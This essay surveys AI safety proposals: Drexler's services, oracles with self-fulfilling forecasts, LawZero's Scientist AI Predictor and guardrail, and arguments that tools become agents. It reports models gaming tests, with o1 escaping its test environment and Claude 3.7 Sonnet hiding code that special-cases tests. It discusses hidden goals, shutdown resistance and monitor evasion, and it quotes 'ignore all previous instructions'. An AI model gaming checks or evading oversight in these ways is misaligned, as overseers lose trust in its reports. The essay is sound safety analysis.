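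Drexler argued that the pressure to remove people depends on the decision. People will hand missile defence and high-speed trading over to AI because both reward fast reactions. Strategy allows more time, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer excellent options, so he expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority. Ngo's example of a chief executive is a harder case, because shareholders can replace an executive who adds nothing.

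### After language models

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. He hadn't foreseen that developers would then train one general model on a huge range of text and adapt it to translation, programming, medical questions and many other tasks.

With enough tasks, adapting one general model costs less than training a separate system for each. If each separate system costs C, then systems for n tasks cost n × C. A general model costs a large sum B once, plus a small sum a to adapt it to each task, for a total of B + n × a. However, building the services on the same model has a drawback for Drexler's scheme, because a flaw in that model can reappear in every service, including those meant to catch the flaw.

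In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reassessed the model. He thought its abstract picture still fit reality quite well, but conceded that language models had weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to build, and he thought people probably would build them. He wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful than a well-organised set of narrower ones.

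Two years later he found a new place for general models. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, called generality itself a speciality, in which large models understand requests and coordinate, while smaller ones supply depth. His argument rests on training costs. The computation needed grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and the best amount of text grows with the number of parameters, so

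computation ∝ (number of parameters)².

The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one. Drexler acknowledged that this ignores the work of finding experts, preparing specialised data and coordinating the results, which had so far made general models the easier choice.

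His example of the new pattern was Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He also noted that the strongest models for vision and speech recognition were still far smaller than the leading language models. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to go further towards specialisation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they reject general AI as a goal, partly because they doubt that humans are truly general.

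In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler counts the spread of "agentic" workflows as support for his view, because they organise work on particular tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. The teams of agents in use by December 2026 resemble his model in some ways, since they divide work and have separate roles. But if every member runs on the same general model, a reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. Some assignments are also no longer bounded. The AI managers of the café and the shop described earlier have continuing jobs, closer to that of Ngo's chief executive than to a translator's.

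Teams also need something like Ngo's overseer. Drexler himself warned in 2025 that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources with minimal capabilities of its own. Testing such a model in isolation could miss the danger, because most of what it can do depends on the services it can call.

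## A predictor trained to have no interest in the effects of its answers

Drexler wanted to make AI safer by dividing the work among many limited systems. Other researchers studied oracles, which are single, very capable systems restricted to answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, also at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined ways to control an oracle, such as isolating it physically, limiting what it knows and shaping its motives. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

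An oracle can be dangerous even if it only makes forecasts and its builders reward it only for accuracy. It may score better by steering the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, like a footballer who predicts defeat and then throws the game.

Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with a probability of 10%. If it announces 99%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with a probability of 99%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For an accurate forecast p, the average error is

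p × (1 − p),

which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. Training that rewarded low error on published forecasts would favour an oracle that ruins the bank, although none of its forecasts would be false.

Armstrong later proposed randomly hiding a small share of an oracle's answers from everyone and rewarding it only for those, so that it gains nothing by influencing its readers. It would then forecast the bank's chances in a world where nobody had seen the forecast.

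Bengio and colleagues drew on a related idea for their Scientist AI, but they want to prevent the system from acquiring preferences in the first place. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely statements are to be true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Software first sorts the training text into facts and records of who said what. The Predictor then learns to estimate probabilities from the sorted text, and a scaffold releases or withholds each answer.

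### Sorting facts from claims

A language model trains on unaltered text, where false claims and measured values appear in the same form. Bengio and colleagues propose first converting all the training data into statements that are definitely true, which they call contextualisation. Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven theorems would go in as facts. Everything else would become a record that someone made a claim, with the source, place and date. These examples come from their paper and LawZero's plain-language account.

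| Original material | What the Predictor trains on |
|---|---|
| A measured average temperature of 55.9°F in Zagreb in 2024 | The temperature, as a fact |
| "Hello!" | A record that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" |
| "Red is the best color" | A record that Bengio said so |
| A claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward | A record that the Flat Earth Society's website made this claim in 2025 |

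The Predictor also has to estimate whether a recorded claim is true, because its truth may help to explain why people made it. Suppose that, before any reports, a chemical has a 10% chance of causing cancer. A certain kind of source has an 80% chance of reporting that the chemical causes cancer if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. One such report multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. A second, independent report raises the probability to 64%, while a copy of the first report adds nothing. A model that only imitated text would learn that people often say the chemical causes cancer, even if many of them had copied each other.

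Contextualisation is also meant to keep human goals out of the Predictor. If a machine in a novel begs its owners not to switch it off, the data record that the novelist wrote those words, and training rewards the Predictor for explaining them. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about bad behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. The designers also expect some protection against malicious instructions, because the Predictor should treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote.

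The Predictor can still model how people write. A user could ask for the probability of each possible next word in a text, so an accurate Predictor could in principle reproduce the output of an ordinary language model. Its training would not push it to imitate people, but someone could use its answers to build a system that does.

Bengio and colleagues have specified what the sorting must do but do not have a finished algorithm. They also need the Predictor to understand plain factual statements in fields where almost all the evidence consists of claims, such as politics or people's intentions. They assume that it will, because one underlying fact can explain reports from many sources. To test this, they propose asking about the same claim in several wordings, or comparing "X is true" with "someone said X", and checking whether the answers are consistent.

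### Estimating probabilities

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability. LawZero's example is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 5%. The target is

P(y | x, D),

the probability that an ideal reasoner would give y after seeing the context and the whole training set D. Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior. The ideal reasoner starts with a prior, which gives every possible explanation of the world some initial probability and favours simple ones, and then shifts weight towards the explanations that fit the data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so the network approximates it.

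On hard questions, a second network called the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and averages its answer over several sets of them. The statements are in ordinary language, so people can inspect them. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

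Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and never on the answers' effects. An honest answer can still be wrong. If training converges as they assume, unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% where the evidence supports less than 90%, becomes rare with enough computation. But this result covers the mix of questions that users actually ask, so the Predictor could still be overconfident on unusual ones.

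### Training without rewards for consequences

The oracle in the bank example went wrong because its score depended on what its forecasts caused. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this through consequence-invariant training. The training procedure may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The Predictor may still learn to forecast such effects. Training can penalise it for misjudging how a published forecast would affect a bank, but not for the effect itself.

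This rules out much of the reinforcement learning behind today's models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes three kinds. "Agentic training" rewards a model for completing tasks with software tools or other people, so it depends directly on results in the world. "Alignment training", which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on an answer's effect on its reader. Both are incompatible with the requirement. The third kind, which trains a model to reason towards answers that a program can check, might still be usable in some form, since the solution to an equation doesn't change when someone reads it. Giving up the rest would remove training that developers rely on to make models good at long tasks.

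The requirement also rules out selecting Predictors by how accurate their forecasts prove after release. Suppose a company trained ten Predictors without any reinforcement learning, released them all and kept the one with the most accurate bank forecasts. It might well keep one whose forecast of a bank run had caused the run. Bengio and colleagues would choose between versions only by their performance on the fixed training data. Events after release can enter a later Predictor's data as ordinary records, but they can't affect the training of the current one.

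The paper also gives a mathematical version, which uses symmetry. Take all possible futures that follow from the same past, and let σ be any way of swapping them that leaves the prior unchanged. For example, σ might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every Predictor Q and every such swap. In other words, the objective can't favour a Predictor for leading to one of two futures that the prior treats as equivalent.

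The authors illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. Published forecasts affect the odds of each step. A Predictor with perfect left-right symmetry must be identical to its mirror image, so it could not steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. But it could steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which the authors have not analysed. They concede that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly lack it, so they require it of the training process instead.

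### Releasing or withholding an answer

The scaffold around the Predictor decides what users see. It first asks for the answer, then asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm would be if the scaffold released that answer and if it stayed silent. The designers choose the harm. With p₁ for the probability of harm after release and p₀ for the probability after silence, the excess log-odds are

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

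and a negative result counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

Suppose the risk of harm is 1% if the scaffold withholds the answer and 3% if it releases it. The odds of harm are then 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, if the answer is withheld and 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309, if it is released. The logarithms of these odds are about −4.60 and −3.48, so their difference, Δ, is about 1.1. A scaffold with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer, and one with a threshold of 1.5 would release it. The paper does not recommend a value for the threshold.

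Log-odds treat rare and common harms very differently:

| Risk if silent | Risk if released | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 |

With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised a one-in-a-million risk to three in a million, but release one that raised a risk from 50% to 52%. This rule may be right for a pandemic, where even tiny risks matter, but it seems too strict for minor harms and too lax for harms that are already likely. The designers set a minimum probability to avoid infinite values, and a high enough minimum would stop the scaffold from reacting to the tiniest risks.

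In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

The rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice. If a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact, silence could be more dangerous than answering, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. The risks from many harmless-looking answers can also add up. If the increases accumulated, 100 answers that each added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm would raise a risk of 1% to about 60%, even though each answer would be allowed under a threshold of 0.5. They suggest a total risk budget for the whole period of use, but have not worked out how to divide it among answers.

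The scaffold must also deal with forecasts that affect their own truth. A forecast q is consistent if the Predictor would still give q after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(y | x, release q).

The bank has two consistent forecasts, 10% and 99%. The scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule, such as publishing the one with the lower predicted harm, which is 10%. Some questions have no consistent answer. If a forecast above 50% keeps drivers at home and cuts the chance of a traffic jam to 10%, while a forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 80%, every forecast is wrong once published. The scaffold would then publish 50%, which has the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting chance. In both cases the scaffold chooses partly by consequences, but it does so in code that people can read and audit.

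### What the theorem bounds

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adds more randomness, so the same recipe can produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would together raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit, compared with permanent silence. Their theorem bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step:

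P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If we sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar scores on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

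The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the average over all groups can't be higher. The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once a limit on C is granted. The safety case therefore depends on the paper's reasons for thinking C and R are small.

Their argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical messages each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors in a group made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

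0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The figure is meant only to illustrate the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the answers all come from the same weights, so their errors probably aren't independent. If 1% of the Predictors in a group shared a blind spot, for example about slow emotional manipulation, that blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least 1%.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad bias would make a Predictor less accurate and so tend to move it into a group with worse scores. That doesn't reduce R, the share in the worst group. An appendix gives a finer bound that treats each group separately, so a well-trained Predictor could have a low risk even if poorly trained ones did not. They also acknowledge there that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the score. A blind spot about a rare kind of harm might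 be such an error, unless training includes enough questions about it, which they require.

They argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if whatever made a Predictor easy to train also tended to make it dangerous. They suggest checking for this by comparing Predictors with similar scores.

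Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove the claim. The case also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the answers towards harm, and that a scaffold using the ideal posterior would be safe enough over the whole deployment. Under these assumptions, a simpler result holds without any limit on C, because a Predictor that keeps approaching the posterior eventually becomes as safe as the posterior. Real training stops before that point, so the case still needs the main theorem.

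### Objections and limits

Other researchers raised several of the main objections years before the safety case appeared. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, and accuracy might be such a goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that training scores the Predictor on a fixed set of data, so seizing more computers next year or making the world more predictable would not improve its score.

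Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training could produce a network that pursues a goal of its own, even if the training objective didn't reward one. Such a network might answer almost everything accurately and lie only when it mattered. The reply is again that the lies would need coordination, which is rare and which training doesn't encourage. The bound depends most on assumptions here, because the network's goal could cause all its lies, without thousands of separate accidents.

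Eliciting latent knowledge is the related problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in 2021. The Explainer has to state what the answer depends on, so it helps with knowledge that the network can put into words, but it may not reveal knowledge that stays in the network's internal activity.

Some of Yudkowsky's objections to tool AI would apply even to a perfectly honest Predictor, because it estimates only the statements that someone thinks to ask about.

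The guarantee also excludes several risks. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, and anyone who obtained the Predictor without its scaffold could ask about the toxin freely. Nor does it cover honest mistakes, because it measures danger by what the ideal posterior would predict from the available data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still help to cause it. The guarantee also leaves out attacks that use specially designed questions, interactions between several Predictors, and agents that others build on top of a Predictor.

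The designers also have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that writing a definition robust enough to withstand a powerful optimiser might amount to solving the whole alignment problem. Their design can use a less robust definition, because only the scaffold uses it and training never optimises against it.

### LawZero's progress and its plans for agents

LawZero launched in June 2025. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that the organization had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and could grow to 100 within a year. Its managers hadn't decided what the final product would be. Their immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models, although one of them thought LawZero might eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

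After the safety case, LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

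So far LawZero has published more theory than tests. In late November 2026, its research page listed no results from a trained Predictor, but it did list an experiment on existing open-weight language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some of the disturbances resembled a technique that developers use in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training. This supports LawZero's worry about current models, but it doesn't test the proposed replacement.

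LawZero intends to go beyond a system that only answers questions. Its press release for the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". When Bengio launched the organisation, he already hoped to use the Predictor to design safe agents as well as to guard against unsafe ones.

The simplest arrangement puts the Predictor between an ordinary agent and the world. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a database, and the Predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. If the risk is too high, the scaffold blocks the action. The whole system is then an agent, even though the Predictor isn't. Bengio and colleagues also let the scaffold run searches or programs for the Predictor, as long as these only serve to improve the current answer and the Predictor's training never rewards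 it for their effects.

Supervising an agent is harder than withholding answers. An agent can't always stop safely halfway through a task, so the scaffold needs a cautious default action for each situation. An agent can also try again after a refusal. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent proposed 1,000 variants of a harmful action and the errors were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one got through. An agent that learned from each refusal might need fewer attempts.

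## The argument that tools will be turned into agents

LawZero's plan to extend its Predictor to agents is voluntary, but Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that almost every useful tool faces pressure to become an agent. The essay, which largely predates the language model GPT-3, gives two reasons: agents are worth more money because they don't have to wait for people, and they can become more intelligent because acting helps them learn. Stuart Armstrong and Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, reached related conclusions by thinking about what good planning requires.

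### The person as the slowest step

Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only one part gets faster. Suppose a decision takes one unit of time. A person's review takes a share s of it, and the AI's work takes the rest, 1 − s. If the AI becomes k times faster, the decision takes s + (1 − s)/k, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

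1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

As k grows, the time the AI takes shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If human review takes half the time, s is 0.5, and the process can never run more than twice as fast. Branwen calls this a "crippling disadvantage" in high-frequency trading.

For a decision that first takes two hours, half of them for review, the times are as follows.

| Speed of the AI | Time with review | Speed-up with review | Time without review |
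|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 120 minutes | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 1.8 | 6 minutes |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 1.98 | 36 seconds |

At the start, dropping the review would only halve the time. Once the AI is 100 times faster, dropping the review would make the process about 100 times faster. The reviewer works as well as ever, but the company loses more and more speed by keeping the review. Branwen adds that a company might then accept an AI that was worse than the person in many other respects.

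Amdahl's law limits how fast a company can make a single decision, but not how many decisions it can make. A company with many separate decisions can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, although its wage bill grows with its output. Removing review also saves little time if another step is much slower. If a clinical trial takes 1,000 days and its approval takes one, removing the approval saves about 0.1 per cent of the time. The pressure to remove human review is therefore strongest where the AI's own work takes up most of the remaining time, as in trading or programming.

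### When the reviewer adds mistakes

People can also make the result worse. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the game to the program but still helped it win by choosing among the moves it suggested. Around 2007, players increasingly won because their program could exploit the other player's errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

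A little algebra explains why this happens. Let e be the chance that the AI's choice is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong choice, and m the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. With review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)m.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's wrong choices and changes 1% of its right choices to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 5.9%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 1.5%. Reviewers may also get worse as they lose practice, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation without thinking.

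Chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules define a mistake. In medicine or hiring, the reviewer also has to decide what counts as a good result, and a better AI doesn't remove the need for that decision. Branwen also cites airlines, where human error causes most accidents, and wonders whether pilots make flying safer on balance. Accident records aren't enough to tell, because they leave out the flights that pilots saved.

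### Law, liability and customers

The argument so far is only about competition. If agents are cheaper and faster than tools, a safety plan can't rely on everyone choosing tools voluntarily, but this doesn't show whether agents are safe or dangerous. The argument also assumes that a company that removes its reviewers keeps the savings and can leave most of the resulting harm to others.

Suppose a reviewer costs $20 per decision, and removing the reviewer raises the chance of a $500,000 accident by one in 10,000. The expected extra harm is $50 per decision. A company that must pay for all of that harm will keep the reviewer. If the courts make it pay only a fifth, its expected cost is $10 and it will remove the reviewer, even though the public loses more than the company saves. A law that required human approval would change the calculation, at least for companies that obeyed it.

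Branwen writes that people want to arrive without driving, not to get good directions. That is true of many errands, but some people like driving, and some patients would pay more for a doctor's judgement. The economic argument holds only if such customers are too few or too poor to support a business.

Branwen acknowledges much of this. He writes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Armed forces have fewer outside constraints, since an enemy can't sue them. Branwen describes an American drone programme so short of pilots that human control was becoming a formality.

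### Acting in order to learn

Branwen's second argument is that agents will be better than tools at thinking, as well as at doing work. A system that can choose its data, computation and experiments wastes less effort on what it has already learned. The simplest case is the advantage of adaptive over fixed sampling.

An engineer wants to know, to within one kilogram, the load at which a type of cable breaks. The answer is between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and each test uses a new, identical cable. If the engineer must choose all the loads in advance, the only sure method is to test every whole kilogram, which takes 999 cables. If the engineer can choose each load after seeing the previous result, the first test can be at 500. If the cable holds, the next load is 750, and if it breaks, the next is 250. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

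Finding the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests with a fixed plan and log₂(1/ε) with an adaptive one. Real problems are noisier, and the gains are usually smaller. For statistical experiments, Branwen mentions improvements of 50% or more over simple designs. Choosing tests adaptively still helps because most possible tests have a predictable result and so provide very little information.

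This doesn't yet require an agent. A tool could recommend a load of 500 kilograms, wait for the engineer to report the result and then recommend the next load. Karnofsky proposed this arrangement in 2012, and an engineer could easily manage ten rounds of it. The arrangement fails when learning takes millions of rounds. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing itself. Nobody could have approved every move, so in such cases the argument about learning becomes another version of the argument about speed.

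Many of Branwen's other examples are choices inside the program, such as which part of a sentence to process more closely or how long to keep computing. A tool can make these choices without affecting anything outside the program. AlphaGo played its practice games in a simulation, and people could limit the finished program to suggesting moves. Much of the evidence therefore supports adaptive methods of training and computing rather than giving a system control of something like a bank account.

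He also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can take no action except to communicate, and it is then a tool. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A the larger set of things an agent can do, and V(x) the value of doing x, then

max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

The agent does at least as well as the tool, and can do better where actions help. Branwen says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough time horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. He adds that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

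The inequality compares the best behaviour in each set, but training may not find the best. The larger set also contains the worst behaviour, including disasters that a tool could not cause by itself. So the proof is not evidence that an agent is safe, since an agent that could behave as a tool may still do something else.

A system can also become more like an agent while people still carry out every action. Branwen's example is YouTube, which switched its recommendations from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning that counted later effects on viewers, who still chose what to click. A researcher on the project called the change the largest launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

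### A tool that recommends its own release

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI's answers could create pressure to turn it into an agent. A user asks the tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone else on the project. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

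For example, a company might ask how to answer 10,000 letters a month as cheaply as possible. It could hire 20 people to copy out the tool's drafts, or it could let the tool send its own replies. A good planner would recommend letting the tool reply, even if it had no wish for freedom. Armstrong notes that the plan could also be less direct, and might involve copying the AI's software into an agent or leading people to consult the tool so often that they always follow its advice.

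Commenters objected that a tool can be told to do a limited task and stop. Armstrong answered that a tool that suggests one plan and stops can still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. Another commenter thought only a system that could consider changes to itself would produce such plans. Armstrong conceded that his argument clearly worked only in a toy example, and that establishing its relevance to real systems would take much longer.

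The safety risk depends on whether anyone notices what the plan does. A manager who reads "let the system send its own replies" can refuse it, like any other suggestion on Karnofsky's list. Armstrong goes further and concludes that the tool is "motivated" to become an agent. A recommendation doesn't imply a motive, and the tool would have a reason to hide the suggestion only if it chose its words for their effect on the reader. The recommendation also depends on whether the user has accounted for every relevant drawback. If the law forbids automatic replies, or customers dislike them, a competent planner will rank the plan lower.

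### Persistence on long tasks

Soares (2023) makes an argument that concerns safety more directly. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite a wide range of obstacles, regardless of what happens inside the system. Soares thinks that succeeding at long tasks requires this, because unexpected problems keep disrupting plans, and a system that gave up or changed its aim each time would never finish.

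In an earlier comment, Soares explained why people can't just ask a tool for a complete plan in advance. A project with ten experiments and three possible results for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of results. A complete plan would need instructions for every sequence, including those with results that call for new theories. It is far easier to keep the reasoner involved and let it respond to the results as they come in.

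Soares also argues that a system may pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good food and admiration, and later they invented birth control. Training might likewise produce a system that is very good at removing obstacles to a goal nobody chose, and an attempt to shut the system down would be one of those obstacles.

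In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano said that Soares was using "wanting" in two senses. If a user asks a language model for X, it suggests ways to get X and adapts them to obstacles, so it fits Soares's definition. But if the user asks for Y instead, the model will help with Y. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system whose goals people can't control or test, and success at long tasks doesn't prove that a system has such goals.

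Ryan Greenblatt described how people could keep that control. They would hold the long-term goal themselves, or in an ordinary program, and ask the model at each point for the next good action. To train such a model for six-month projects, reviewers could rate an hour of its work at a time by how useful it seemed. Greenblatt granted that this might perform worse than training on final results, and that the argument would fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from programs that people had designed.

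One commenter who agreed with Soares answered that persistence and control were separate questions and that Soares had made a claim only about persistence. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought that the post restated familiar concerns and did not prove that disaster was likely. The reviewer listed three ways it might be avoided: an AI might also want to act with integrity, it might want its goal in a way that never made betrayal attractive, or people might stay in the loop and not build such systems at all.

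*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, describes two cases that provide some evidence for unintended goals. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the answers a test expected, and users reported that it hid such code in other files. Nobody had asked for this, but training had rewarded passing tests. Both cases support Soares's claim about unintended goals better than the claim about persistence, because neither involved a long project or resistance to being shut down.

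### Intelligence supplied without goals

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence and agency have to grow together. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift truck. Barak can't carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres, as the champion strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. That strength belongs to the whole system, and intelligence might too. A person or an agent could use the abilities of a model that only predicts text, and the goals would come from that user.

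In the comments, Barak replied to Branwen that the relation between tools and agents was "not so much about competition but specialization". He said developers had spent about 99.9% of the computation on training the predictor, and a light adapter turned it into a chatbot or an agent. They could not have taken trillions of training steps if the system had needed to act and wait for a reward at each one. Barak did not claim that companies would avoid agents or that people must always stay in the loop.

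*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, supports part of this. Ord estimates how much a model can learn from each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Late in prediction training, each token supplies about three bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a task that the model either passes or fails supplies at most one bit, however long the attempt. If the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in prediction training. Ord thinks this is why prediction gave models such broad abilities, while reinforcement learning mainly deepens the skills it directly trains. He adds that some bits are more valuable than others, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

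Barak thinks that if many agents use the same AI tool, many competing agents are more likely than one dominant system, though not necessarily safer. Kokotajlo replied, much as Tallinn had told Karnofsky, that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and added that competition gives people reasons to do so. He also thought that enough training in prediction would eventually produce agency even if nobody set out to build an agent, especially if the model learned to predict the actions of its own earlier versions.

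### From predicting text to completing tasks

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could only continue a text. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how ChatGPT, a later system based on GPT-3, built its answers one word at a time, choosing each word with some randomness. According to Ord, progress from 2018 to 2023 came mostly from more of the same training. OpenAI increased the amount of training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

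Developers first used scaffolds to make these predictors act. ChatGPT was poor at multiplication, for example, but *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* (2023) describes how a GPT model could call an outside program to do the calculation. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, kept a model working towards a goal. Scaffolds did not change the model's training, so its agency was the kind Greenblatt thought people could redirect.

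From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and then to complete tasks. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all the improvement in its flagship models came from further training of that base model. In 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google promoted agents as their next products.

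A comparison by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gives an idea of how much the later training added. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to OpenAI's publication of its prediction loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. The following figures compare that loss with Anthropic's index of general capability, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports from Kaplan's article.

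| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored below o1 and o3. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) found a similar pattern among open-weight models. Newer reasoning models that predicted equally well still gained 6.9 points a year on a different capability index, about half of the 13.3 points the best open-weight models gained overall. That half includes gains from everything other than better prediction, such as longer reasoning at run time, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of it.

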